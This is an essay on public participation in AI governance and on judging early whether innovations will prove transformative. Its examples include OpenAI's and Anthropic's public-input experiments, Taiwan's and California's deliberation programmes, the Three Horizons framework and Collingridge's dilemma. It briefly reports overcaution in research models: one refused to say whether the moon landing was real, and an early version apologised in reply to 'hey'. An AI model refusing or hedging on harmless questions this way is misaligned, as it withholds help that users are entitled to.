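OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the ten winning teams learned. One team, Collective Dialogues, worked with US participants on policies for AI assistants, including how to handle questions about vaccines. Every guideline it produced had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But each session included a few people who thought it was wrong to stop an assistant answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote overrode them. Several teams found that opinions changed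 often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition software performed poorly on the local languages.

OpenAI published the teams' code and set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The clearest product so far is a survey, reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). More than 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to every prompt. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time.

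That figure is less impressive than it looks. If OpenAI compared the rankings pair by pair, two random rankings would agree on about half the pairs. The model had also learned from human preference data before it ranked anything, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers used AI to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Reviewers inside the company then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody checked with the participants that the proposals reflected what they had meant.

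OpenAI had a fair reason not to let the survey decide. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt separately, without weighing one principle against another, and they could not see how a permissive rule might help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. But OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, especially the platform rules that customers cannot override, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

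In the 2025 survey, OpenAI also asked new people new questions, using its own method. OpenAI gained experience and some useful warnings from the grants, but it would be an overstatement to say that the people who took part changed how ChatGPT behaves.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic's experiment went further in one respect, by training a model on what the public said. The company was already using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. These choices replace many of the human rankings that RLHF relies on. Anthropic's employees had compiled the list of principles, or constitution, and the company's paper *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave Anthropic an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

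In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, asked the public for a different list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. They used a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not let them match by race. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter had been confused and gone off topic. The filter was understandable, but it excluded people whom AI will also affect.

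Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, including seven that drew on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything this kind of training could not achieve, such as a demand that AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

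The researchers chose among these using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a person in the first group would agree and the probability that a person in the second would, then multiplied the two probabilities.

Suppose the larger group is exactly twice the size of the smaller one. If 98 percent of the larger group and 62 percent of the smaller group like a statement, 86 percent of everyone likes it, but it scores 0.98 × 0.62, or about 0.61. A statement that 86 percent of each group likes has the same overall support but scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same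 number as Anthropic's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal paper, welcomes the experiment but points out that it involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication lets the smaller group keep out a principle it dislikes, but not add one that only it wants. For example, participants proposed that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, but neither principle was included. A constitution built this way leaves out the questions that divide people most, and somebody still has to settle them.

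The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
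|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge (MMLU)** | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| **School mathematics (GSM8K)** | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| **Helpfulness, Elo rating from human judges** | 6 | 8 |
| **Harmlessness, Elo rating from human judges** | 0 | 22 |
| **Social bias (BBQ)** | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |

Elo ratings work as they do in chess, and a gap of 22 points means that judges would prefer the second model about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's summary reports no significant difference. The public's model was also more likely to answer some factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model declined more often when asked for political opinions.

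These results are good evidence that a company can use principles from the public without making its model noticeably worse. They are weaker evidence that the public influenced the model's behavior, because the researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

Both were research models, and very little of the public's list reached Anthropic's products. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic took one principle from the exercise, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and added it to Claude's constitution. Most of the constitution's other principles were unchanged from the version Anthropic published in May 2023.

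In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a 79-page document, according to the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic had come to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons behind its values to cope with unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* credits feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude but doesn't mention any public process. The new format may make such a process harder to run, because a thousand people can't vote on 79 pages of connected reasoning as easily as on one-line statements.

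### Taiwan and California

Governments have run similar exercises, and Taiwan's came closest to changing a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people. It chose about 450 of the volunteers to reflect the population, and they met online to discuss false and fraudulent content, including AI-generated advertisements that used celebrities' faces. Participants supported making platforms verify advertisers and holding the platforms responsible for losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers.

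The law matches what the assembly wanted and followed soon after, but some version of it might well have passed without the assembly. Scam advertisements were already a national grievance, and Taiwan had tightened its rules on online investment advertisements the year before.

California's process is newer and much more open-ended. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's online programme for public deliberation, to every resident for the first time. In *California wants to hear from you on AI*, the California Office of Data and Innovation asked people about AI's impact on jobs and the economy. According to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026), the state planned to collect comments from anyone who wished to contribute, then bring together a smaller representative group for live discussions later in the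 year.

The second stage is important because the first attracts people who already have something to say. The second should also produce more than a poll. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, half of Bay Area residents say AI has already changed their career paths, while majorities elsewhere in the state say it has not affected their jobs at all. A survey would average these answers, but people in a discussion have to consider each other's situations and what they would give up. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly says that polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge particular proposals.

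In October, Newsom released a report on residents' priorities. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state had asked about jobs, but residents wanted to talk about companies, data centres and safety. That gave them some influence over the agenda, more than either company's experiment did.

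It is unclear whether the recommendations will influence decisions. They are supposed to "help guide policy decisions" and add to a set of laws that includes SB 53, which Newsom signed before the process began. No law has yet come from the report, though two months is too short a time to expect one. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with the report. Officials created the programme by administrative action, according to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 2103, a bill to make it permanent. Without such a law, a new governor could stop the programme.

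| Process | Who chose the question? | Did the result bind anyone? | Who could end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's grants and survey** | OpenAI, although grant teams could write their own | No, OpenAI chose what to adopt | OpenAI |
| **Anthropic's public constitution** | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No, Anthropic adopted one principle | Anthropic |
| **Taiwan's assembly** | The digital ministry | No, but the legislature passed similar rules | The government |
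| **Engaged California** | The state, although residents raised other subjects | No | The governor, unless a law protects it |

All four belong somewhere around consultation and placation on Arnstein's ladder. The governments' exercises have one advantage in that voters can dismiss a government that ignores them. This is an imprecise check, since few people choose a governor on a single issue, but the public cannot vote out the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic.

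### The charge of participation-washing

In a 2020 paper, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing". They pointed out that people already contribute to AI in many ways, often without pay or without knowing it, as when someone labels pictures to prove they are human. A company could call this participation, or hold a brief consultation, and look more democratic without giving up any control.

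Some of the companies' own writing invites this criticism. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves and how people use it. A survey is unlikely to achieve that when the company is free to reject its results. The experiments asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one, when to release it or who should profit. Huang and colleagues warned that their own work could distract people from the need for public input into how AI companies govern themselves.

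The companies' openness counts in their favour, since a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have been vaguer. OpenAI told applicants from the start that the results would not be binding, and listed participation-washing among the risks. Anthropic published the votes, the public constitution and a long list of its own judgement calls, including some it regretted. It also disclosed both lists and what it had added, without which critics could not say that one principle reached Claude.

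Public participation can lend a company legitimacy even when no one intends to deceive. Most people who hear that the public helped write an AI's constitution will not check how much of that constitution the company used.

### Do small trials lead to bigger ones?

The usual defence of trials that give the public little power is that participation has to start small. The trials are said to develop methods that later processes will need and lead people to expect a say. OpenAI called its grants "stepping stones". The argument resembles Pel's, that a radical idea has to take a form established organisations will accept.

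The companies have contributed more to using the public's views than to collecting them. Taiwan was using Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber in 2015, long before Anthropic tried it. Anthropic added practical knowledge of how to train a model on the public's statements, which it gained mostly by making mistakes. An early version of the model gave so much weight to avoiding harm that it answered "hey" with an apology for its previous responses. The team also realised too late that it had trained both models on the same set of prompts, some of which had nothing to do with the public's principles. Anthropic doubted that its team could have done the training without close help from the people who invented the method. A public body that wants to repeat the exercise would therefore need a company's cooperation or experts of its own.

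A little evidence suggests that participation also raises expectations. Two of the teams that OpenAI funded found that people who took part in a discussion became more likely to think the public could help to guide AI. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But raised expectations can also lead to disappointment. Arnstein called participation without power "an empty and frustrating process", and nobody has followed the participants in the OpenAI-funded discussions for long enough to know how they feel about the process now.

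In 2011 a group of political scientists in Ireland ran a privately funded citizens' assembly to convince politicians that ordinary people could handle difficult questions. The next year the government set up a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians to consider changes to the constitution. The governing parties had already promised some kind of convention, but the assembly helped to shape the one they created. The convention recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and voters approved it in a binding referendum in 2015.

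The company experiments have not increased the public's power in the same way. OpenAI has progressed from funding research to letting a survey influence its rules, but it still decides what to adopt. Anthropic first ran a public exercise that added one principle to its model's rules, and later wrote a constitution with advice from experts. As a modest next step, either company could keep control but promise in advance to adopt any principle that passes an agreed threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. Going further would be harder than it was in Ireland, where the constitution already required a referendum for any amendment. Nothing comparable obliges an AI company to ask the public before it changes its model's rules.

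## Whether the two kinds can be told apart early

The Irish citizens' assembly of 2011 had no more formal power than the discussions OpenAI paid for in 2023, but it led to far more. Someone choosing between them at the start would have wanted to know which was H2 plus. The labels are most useful at that stage, while people can still change the design or spend the money elsewhere.

### What an early test would have to do

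An early test would have to use facts available at launch. Two people who applied it separately, with the same third horizon in mind, should usually reach the same label. The labels should also be correct more often than guesses based on the base rate, which is how often innovations of that kind succeed.

Judges' labels are reliable only if the judges agree much more often than they would by chance. If two judges each label 30 percent of innovations H2 plus at random, both will choose H2 plus in 9 percent of cases and both will choose something else in 49 percent, so they will agree on 58 percent. If two real judges agreed on 70 percent, that would be only 12 points above chance, out of a possible 42. This fraction, here 0.29, is called Cohen's kappa, and few statisticians would rely on labels with a kappa that low.

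Researchers have scored predictions in other fields against a base rate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts. He reported in 2005 that the experts did worse on average than simple statistical rules.

The main publications on Three Horizons contain no comparable study of whether judges agree or whether their predictions succeed. Sharpe and colleagues did not set out to test the method, and they accept that transformation often becomes apparent only afterwards. Hines and colleagues came closest by comparing old scenarios with later events, but they were judging what had already happened, and they found no clear guidance on when a horizon has shifted. Individual members of their team matched the scenarios to the four types, then one author checked all the matches for consistency. This check makes the results more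 uniform but doesn't show that independent judges would agree.

A study that labelled new innovations and waited to see what became of them could take decades. Hines and colleagues trace Airbnb from the couch-surfing of the late 1990s, through the company's founding in 2008, to its stock market listing in 2020. Even then, in their view, the big hotel companies were operating much as before. A quicker study could give judges fifty old launch announcements with the names removed, tell them which third horizon to assume, and compare their labels with what followed. This study would be imperfect, because the judges would recognise some of the innovations, but it would still be an advance.

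### Leicester's ten characteristics

Graham Leicester, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, describes ten characteristics to look for in his guide *Transformative Innovation* (Triarchy Press). He and his colleagues identified them in their work with public services and communities. The table shortens his descriptions and adds when an outsider could check each one.

| Characteristic | What it means | When an outsider could check |
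|---|---|---|
| **Balanced** | Looks after the old system while bringing in the new | In use |
| **Inspiring** | Gives hope to participants and others | At launch, as a matter of opinion |
| **Long-term** | Takes the future into account | At launch, from its plans |
| **Pioneering** | Tries something counter-cultural and starts small | At launch |
| **Grounded** | Faces the evidence, including people's experience | Partly at launch |
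| **Personally committed** | People bring more than their formal roles require | Partly at launch |
| **Responsible** | Does no harm and does not push people too fast | In use |
| **Resourceful** | Frees resources tied up in the old system | In use |
| **Coherent** | Actions match words at every scale | In use |
| **Still pioneering after success** | Avoids being swallowed by the mainstream | After it has succeeded |

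The last characteristic is the closest to the definition of H2 plus, but nobody can check it until the innovation has succeeded. At launch, outsiders can mostly see only the founders' outlook. OpenAI would have scored well on that in 2015, when it was a small nonprofit with a very long-term aim and researchers who had turned down more money elsewhere. It has since become one of the largest companies in the first horizon.

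Leicester's main example shows that a test can also go wrong in the other direction. The SHINE programme changed how health and care staff in Fife, Scotland, helped older people to live at home. Staff asked each person "what matters to you?" and arranged help around the answer, including help from family and neighbours, instead of checking which standard services the person was eligible for. SHINE began in spring 2011 with one year's funding. In its bid, the programme promised to involve 30 patients in the first year and 100 by the end of the second, but it reached 6 and then 50. It also promised enough coverage to close a hospital ward, which closed anyway.

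Leicester admits that anyone could have written SHINE off as a failure in those two years. It then reached 500 people in the third year and, by the team's estimates, about 5,000 in the fourth and more than 15,000 in the fifth. Even after five years, it was still unclear which of the two kinds SHINE was. The programme had never had a robust evaluation, money had not moved to it from the existing services, and the team worried that using those services' infrastructure would lead to capture.

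Leicester drew his list from his own group's experience. A test of whether the characteristics predict anything would also have to include projects that failed or that the old system absorbed.

### Small wins

Researchers in the Netherlands have developed stricter criteria for "small wins", their term for concrete, far-reaching changes that may add up to a transformation. Catrien Termeer and Tamara Metze published five criteria in 2019, and *Determining the transformative potential of circular agriculture initiatives* (Silvius, Hoogstra and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to farming. A small win has produced finished results, demonstrably contributed to a stated goal, broken with existing routines and beliefs, overcome barriers, and combined technical with social change.

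One of their examples is Kipster, a Dutch egg farm that feeds its hens on leftovers from the food industry. Resource (2026), Wageningen University's magazine, reports that the idea now has followers abroad. But before the farm opened in 2017, it had a design and a supermarket chain willing to buy its eggs, so it could not yet have met the criteria that require finished results and overcome barriers.

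Silvius and colleagues accept that nobody can know beforehand whether an initiative will transform anything. They instead assess its "transformative potential", meaning what it could plausibly contribute if people adopted its current practice more widely. They treat the criteria as matters of degree, which is more realistic than a yes or no but gives two judges more room to disagree.

For *Mechanisms in action* (Schagen, Metze and colleagues, 2024), researchers in eight groups proposed 78 Dutch initiatives in farming, nature, marine research and plant-based materials. The team used the small-wins criteria to choose 31, then studied how these had become more radical, connected with other fields or spread. Following the other 47 as well would have helped to show whether initiatives that met the criteria did better, but the researchers had a different question and used the criteria only to select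 cases.

Some evidence also suggests that meeting the criteria is not enough. *Small wins for grand challenges*, a study of 17 Dutch initiatives by Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken, found that institutional barriers were the hardest to overcome. The initiatives' own ways of building momentum reinforced one another but were generally too weak to transform existing practice, because policy gave them little support. An initiative's prospects therefore depend heavily on decisions others have yet to make.

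### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become clear only after people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life.

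The dilemma is worse for H2 labels than for many other judgements about technology. An engineer can learn something about a new battery's fire risk in a laboratory before anyone sells it. But whether the battery prolongs the old energy system depends partly on how energy companies and regulators respond, and they may not have noticed it when it launches.

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that undoing it costs little. He also suggested keeping several options open and managing entrenchment before a technology becomes too hard to change. A system of many small units, for example, leaves more choices open than a few huge plants that need specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite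 the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

On this approach, a funder would worry less about labelling an innovation correctly at launch and more about how soon a wrong label would become apparent. A health service could try SHINE's question with six patients and stop if it didn't help, but it could not try out a new hospital that way.

### Solar panels and online courses after ten years

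Sharpe and colleagues left two of their examples unresolved in 2016, including whether solar panels would shift power from large energy companies to households.

Solar power has since grown from a little over 1 percent of the world's electricity in 2016 to about 7 percent in 2024. For someone whose third horizon is low-carbon electricity, it is clearly H2 plus. The balance of power between households and companies has changed less, and unevenly. More than half of the world's solar capacity is in large solar farms, most of which sell to the grid as a coal plant would.

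Rooftop solar panels have done better in some places than others. About one Australian home in three has them. In California, after years of lobbying by the big electricity companies, regulators cut payments to new rooftop owners for exported power by about 75 percent from April 2023, and installations then fell sharply. In Pakistan, households, farms and factories bought so many panels in 2024 that utilities had to spread their fixed costs over falling sales.

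The 2016 paper was right that influence over regulation would matter. But "solar panels" was too broad a category to label, because the same equipment serves a giant solar farm and a household trying to leave the grid. A rule on what households earn for exported power would be a better candidate for a label. Who can change the rate is already known when the rule takes effect, and that is what mattered in California.

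The other open example was massive open online courses, or MOOCs, which appeared on the map of Scottish schools. Hopes for them were highest in universities. In 2012 Sebastian Thrun, a founder of the course provider Udacity, predicted that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education.

There has been little sign of that so far. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in *Science* in 2019 that only about 3 percent of people who registered for Harvard and MIT courses on edX in 2017–18 completed them. By then, course providers were turning to professional qualifications and online degrees. Harvard and MIT, which had founded edX as a nonprofit, sold it in 2021 for $800 million to 2U, a company that helped universities run online programmes. Universities kept their degrees and admissions and gained a new way to sell courses, so MOOCs look mostly like H2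 minus to anyone who wanted to replace universities.

Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science, which began in 2014 and cost about $7,000, is an exception. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais compared applicants just above and just below an admissions cut-off and found that few of those below it enrolled elsewhere, so the programme mostly added students who would not otherwise have enrolled. If the third horizon is cheap access to degrees, the programme is a reasonable candidate for H2 plus, although it leaves the university in charge.

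An early warning about MOOCs came from a 2013 University of Pennsylvania survey of people taking its online courses, which found that more than 80 percent already had a degree. This could mean that the courses were serving people whom universities had already served. But the first users of a new technology are often well educated, so everyone else might still follow. The survey was a plainer warning for Scottish schools, because courses that mainly attracted graduates had little to offer a child.

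### How much one good sign is worth

Even a sign that really does favour H2 plus may not make it likely. Suppose that 30 of every 100 innovations are H2 plus, and that some sign appears in 80 percent of those and 40 percent of the others. It will then appear in 24 of the 30 and in 28 of the other 70. Of the 52 innovations that have it, 24 are H2 plus, or 46 percent:

0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

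The sign raises the probability that an innovation is H2 plus from 30 to 46 percent, so a judge who sees it and chooses H2 plus will still be wrong more often than right. A judge who always followed the sign would classify 66 of the 100 innovations correctly: 24 that have it and are H2 plus, and 42 that lack it and are not. A judge who never chose H2 plus would classify 70 correctly.

The sign is more useful for ruling innovations out. Only 6 of the 48 innovations without it, or about 13 percent, are H2 plus, so a funder with many applicants could reasonably look last at those without the sign. Some of the 6 may still be worth having, as SHINE suggests.

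A second sign with the same rates would raise the probability to 63 percent if the two were independent. But good signs tend to appear together. A project with a long-term vision often has inspiring founders too, so the second sign adds less evidence. Ten characteristics that mostly reflect the founders' outlook may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

The 80 and 40 percent are invented, and the starting rate is a rough estimate based on the study by Hines and colleagues, in which 4 of 13 domains went from accommodation to transformation. These were whole domains, such as South African politics and office work. A domain that transforms may contain dozens of innovations that failed on the way, so the rate for single innovations is probably lower. If it is 5 percent, the same sign raises the probability only to about 10 percent.

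### Four questions, tried on three cases

The AI cases suggest four questions that are easier to check than a founder's outlook:

- **Who can revoke it?** Anthropic could drop its general promise to pause because its own board could amend the policy.
- **Who bears the cost?** Large developers could accept California's SB 53 partly because it required much of what they already did.
- **Has it survived a conflict with revenue or state interest?** OpenAI's nonprofit board lost its conflict with staff and Microsoft in 2023.
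- **Does it build capacity outside the incumbent?** Anthropic's public constitution did little of this, since a public body would still need expert help to repeat the exercise.

The table answers them for one company promise, one state institution and one participation exercise, using only facts from the time of launch.

| Question | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Britain's AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | OpenAI's grants for public input, May 2023 |
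|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can revoke it?** | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | The government, without a new law | OpenAI, since the results are not binding |
| **Who bears the cost?** | Anthropic, if it ever has to pause | Taxpayers | OpenAI's nonprofit, which pays $1 million |
| **Has it survived a conflict?** | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| **Does it build outside capacity?** | Little | Yes, outside the companies but inside the state | Some, in ten teams that must publish their findings |

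A judge might have drawn three expectations from these answers, all of which fit what happened. Anthropic would weaken its promise when keeping it became expensive. The institute's testing skills would probably last, but ministers could change what it tested for. OpenAI's grants would leave behind some useful methods but little public power.

The questions were less useful for predicting what each innovation would lead to. Anthropic weakened its promise, but the idea of a safety framework spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and SB 53 later made them enforceable against large developers. For someone who wants proof of safety before release, the 2023 policy may have been H2 plus even though its central promise did not last, a possibility that a judge would have missed by looking only at who could revoke the promise.

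The Irish assembly is even harder to classify with these questions. In 2011 its organisers could have ended it at any time, private funders paid for it, it had not survived any conflict, and it built some capacity outside the government. Those answers are almost the same as for OpenAI's grants. But Ireland already had a referendum rule, which could make a recommendation binding once politicians took it up.

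A possible fifth question is whether some existing rule could make the result binding. It may be a good question, but it comes from the Irish result, just as the other four come from the AI cases, and questions chosen to fit known outcomes will naturally fit them well.

Keeping to launch-date facts reduces this problem but does not remove it, because someone who knows the outcome still decides which facts to include. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told how an event ended judged that ending more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. METR's arrangement inside Anthropic would be a fairer trial, since it began only in October 2026 and nobody knows how it will turn out.

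If people used the questions to award money or approval, incumbents would learn to give good answers. A company could pay an outside group to build "independent" capacity that would disappear with the next grant, or announce an oversight board without giving it any information. In the example above, if the share of other innovations showing the sign rose from 40 to 70 percent, seeing it would raise the probability only from 30 to 33 percent.

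Signs that are hard to fake should stay reliable for longer. A company gives up more when it grants someone else a legal right to block a decision than when it invites them to comment. Legal rights can also change, as when OpenAI abolished its profit caps, so anyone assessing these signs should also look at who would have to agree to a change.

### Labelling once or reviewing repeatedly

A label given only at launch relies on the weakest evidence anyone will have. Capita advises workshop groups to set a date for reviewing their actions, when they can discuss what they have learned and what to adjust. Termeer and Art Dewulf suggest something similar for public policy in *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox* (2018). In their framework, evaluators identify small wins, check whether anything is helping them to grow, and feed the results back into policy. Termeer and Dewulf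 expect this to disappoint anyone who wants quick and comprehensive solutions.

Later evidence can be much more informative. Take an innovation that showed the good sign at launch and has a 46 percent chance of being H2 plus. Suppose that 60 percent of H2 plus innovations remain intact after a serious conflict with revenue, but only 10 percent of the others do. If this one remains intact, the probability that it is H2 plus rises to 84 percent. These rates are also invented, but a conflict plausibly separates the two kinds better than a mission statement does.

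A review can still go wrong if the people running it decide afterwards what counts as success. They should therefore write down the triggers in advance, including the date, the evidence they will use and what they will do about it. For METR's work at Anthropic, someone who wants proof before release might set these for the end of 2027:

| What has happened by then | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|
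| **A law gives outside evaluators access that companies cannot withdraw** | Move the label towards H2 plus |
| **Anthropic delays a release because of a METR finding it had disputed** | Move the label towards H2 plus |
| **Anthropic ends or narrows METR's access after a critical report** | Move the label towards H2 minus |
| **Companies cite their evaluators as a reason not to have a regulator** | Move the label towards H2 minus |
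| **None of these** | Keep the label open and set a new date |

Someone other than Anthropic should hold the list. Anthropic made late changes to its AI research threshold, and even a sensible late change makes the result harder to trust.

The choice of trigger matters as much as fixing it early. If SHINE's funders had agreed to stop unless it reached 30 patients in a year, they would have ended it when it had only 6. A trigger based on whether staff were still asking patients what mattered to them, and arranging help around the answers, would have allowed the programme to grow slowly but ended it if staff had gone back to checking eligibility. Patient numbers would have had to count eventually, since a programme that stays at 6 patients doesn't change a health service.

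Repeated review is still subject to Collingridge's dilemma, because the innovation becomes harder to change while reviewers wait for better evidence, and a review is useful only if someone can still act on it. An expiry date helps, since a grant or law that lapses unless renewed forces a decision while change is still fairly easy. But it also gives opponents of a promising scheme a regular chance to let it lapse, and incumbents usually have more staff to send to the renewal hearing.
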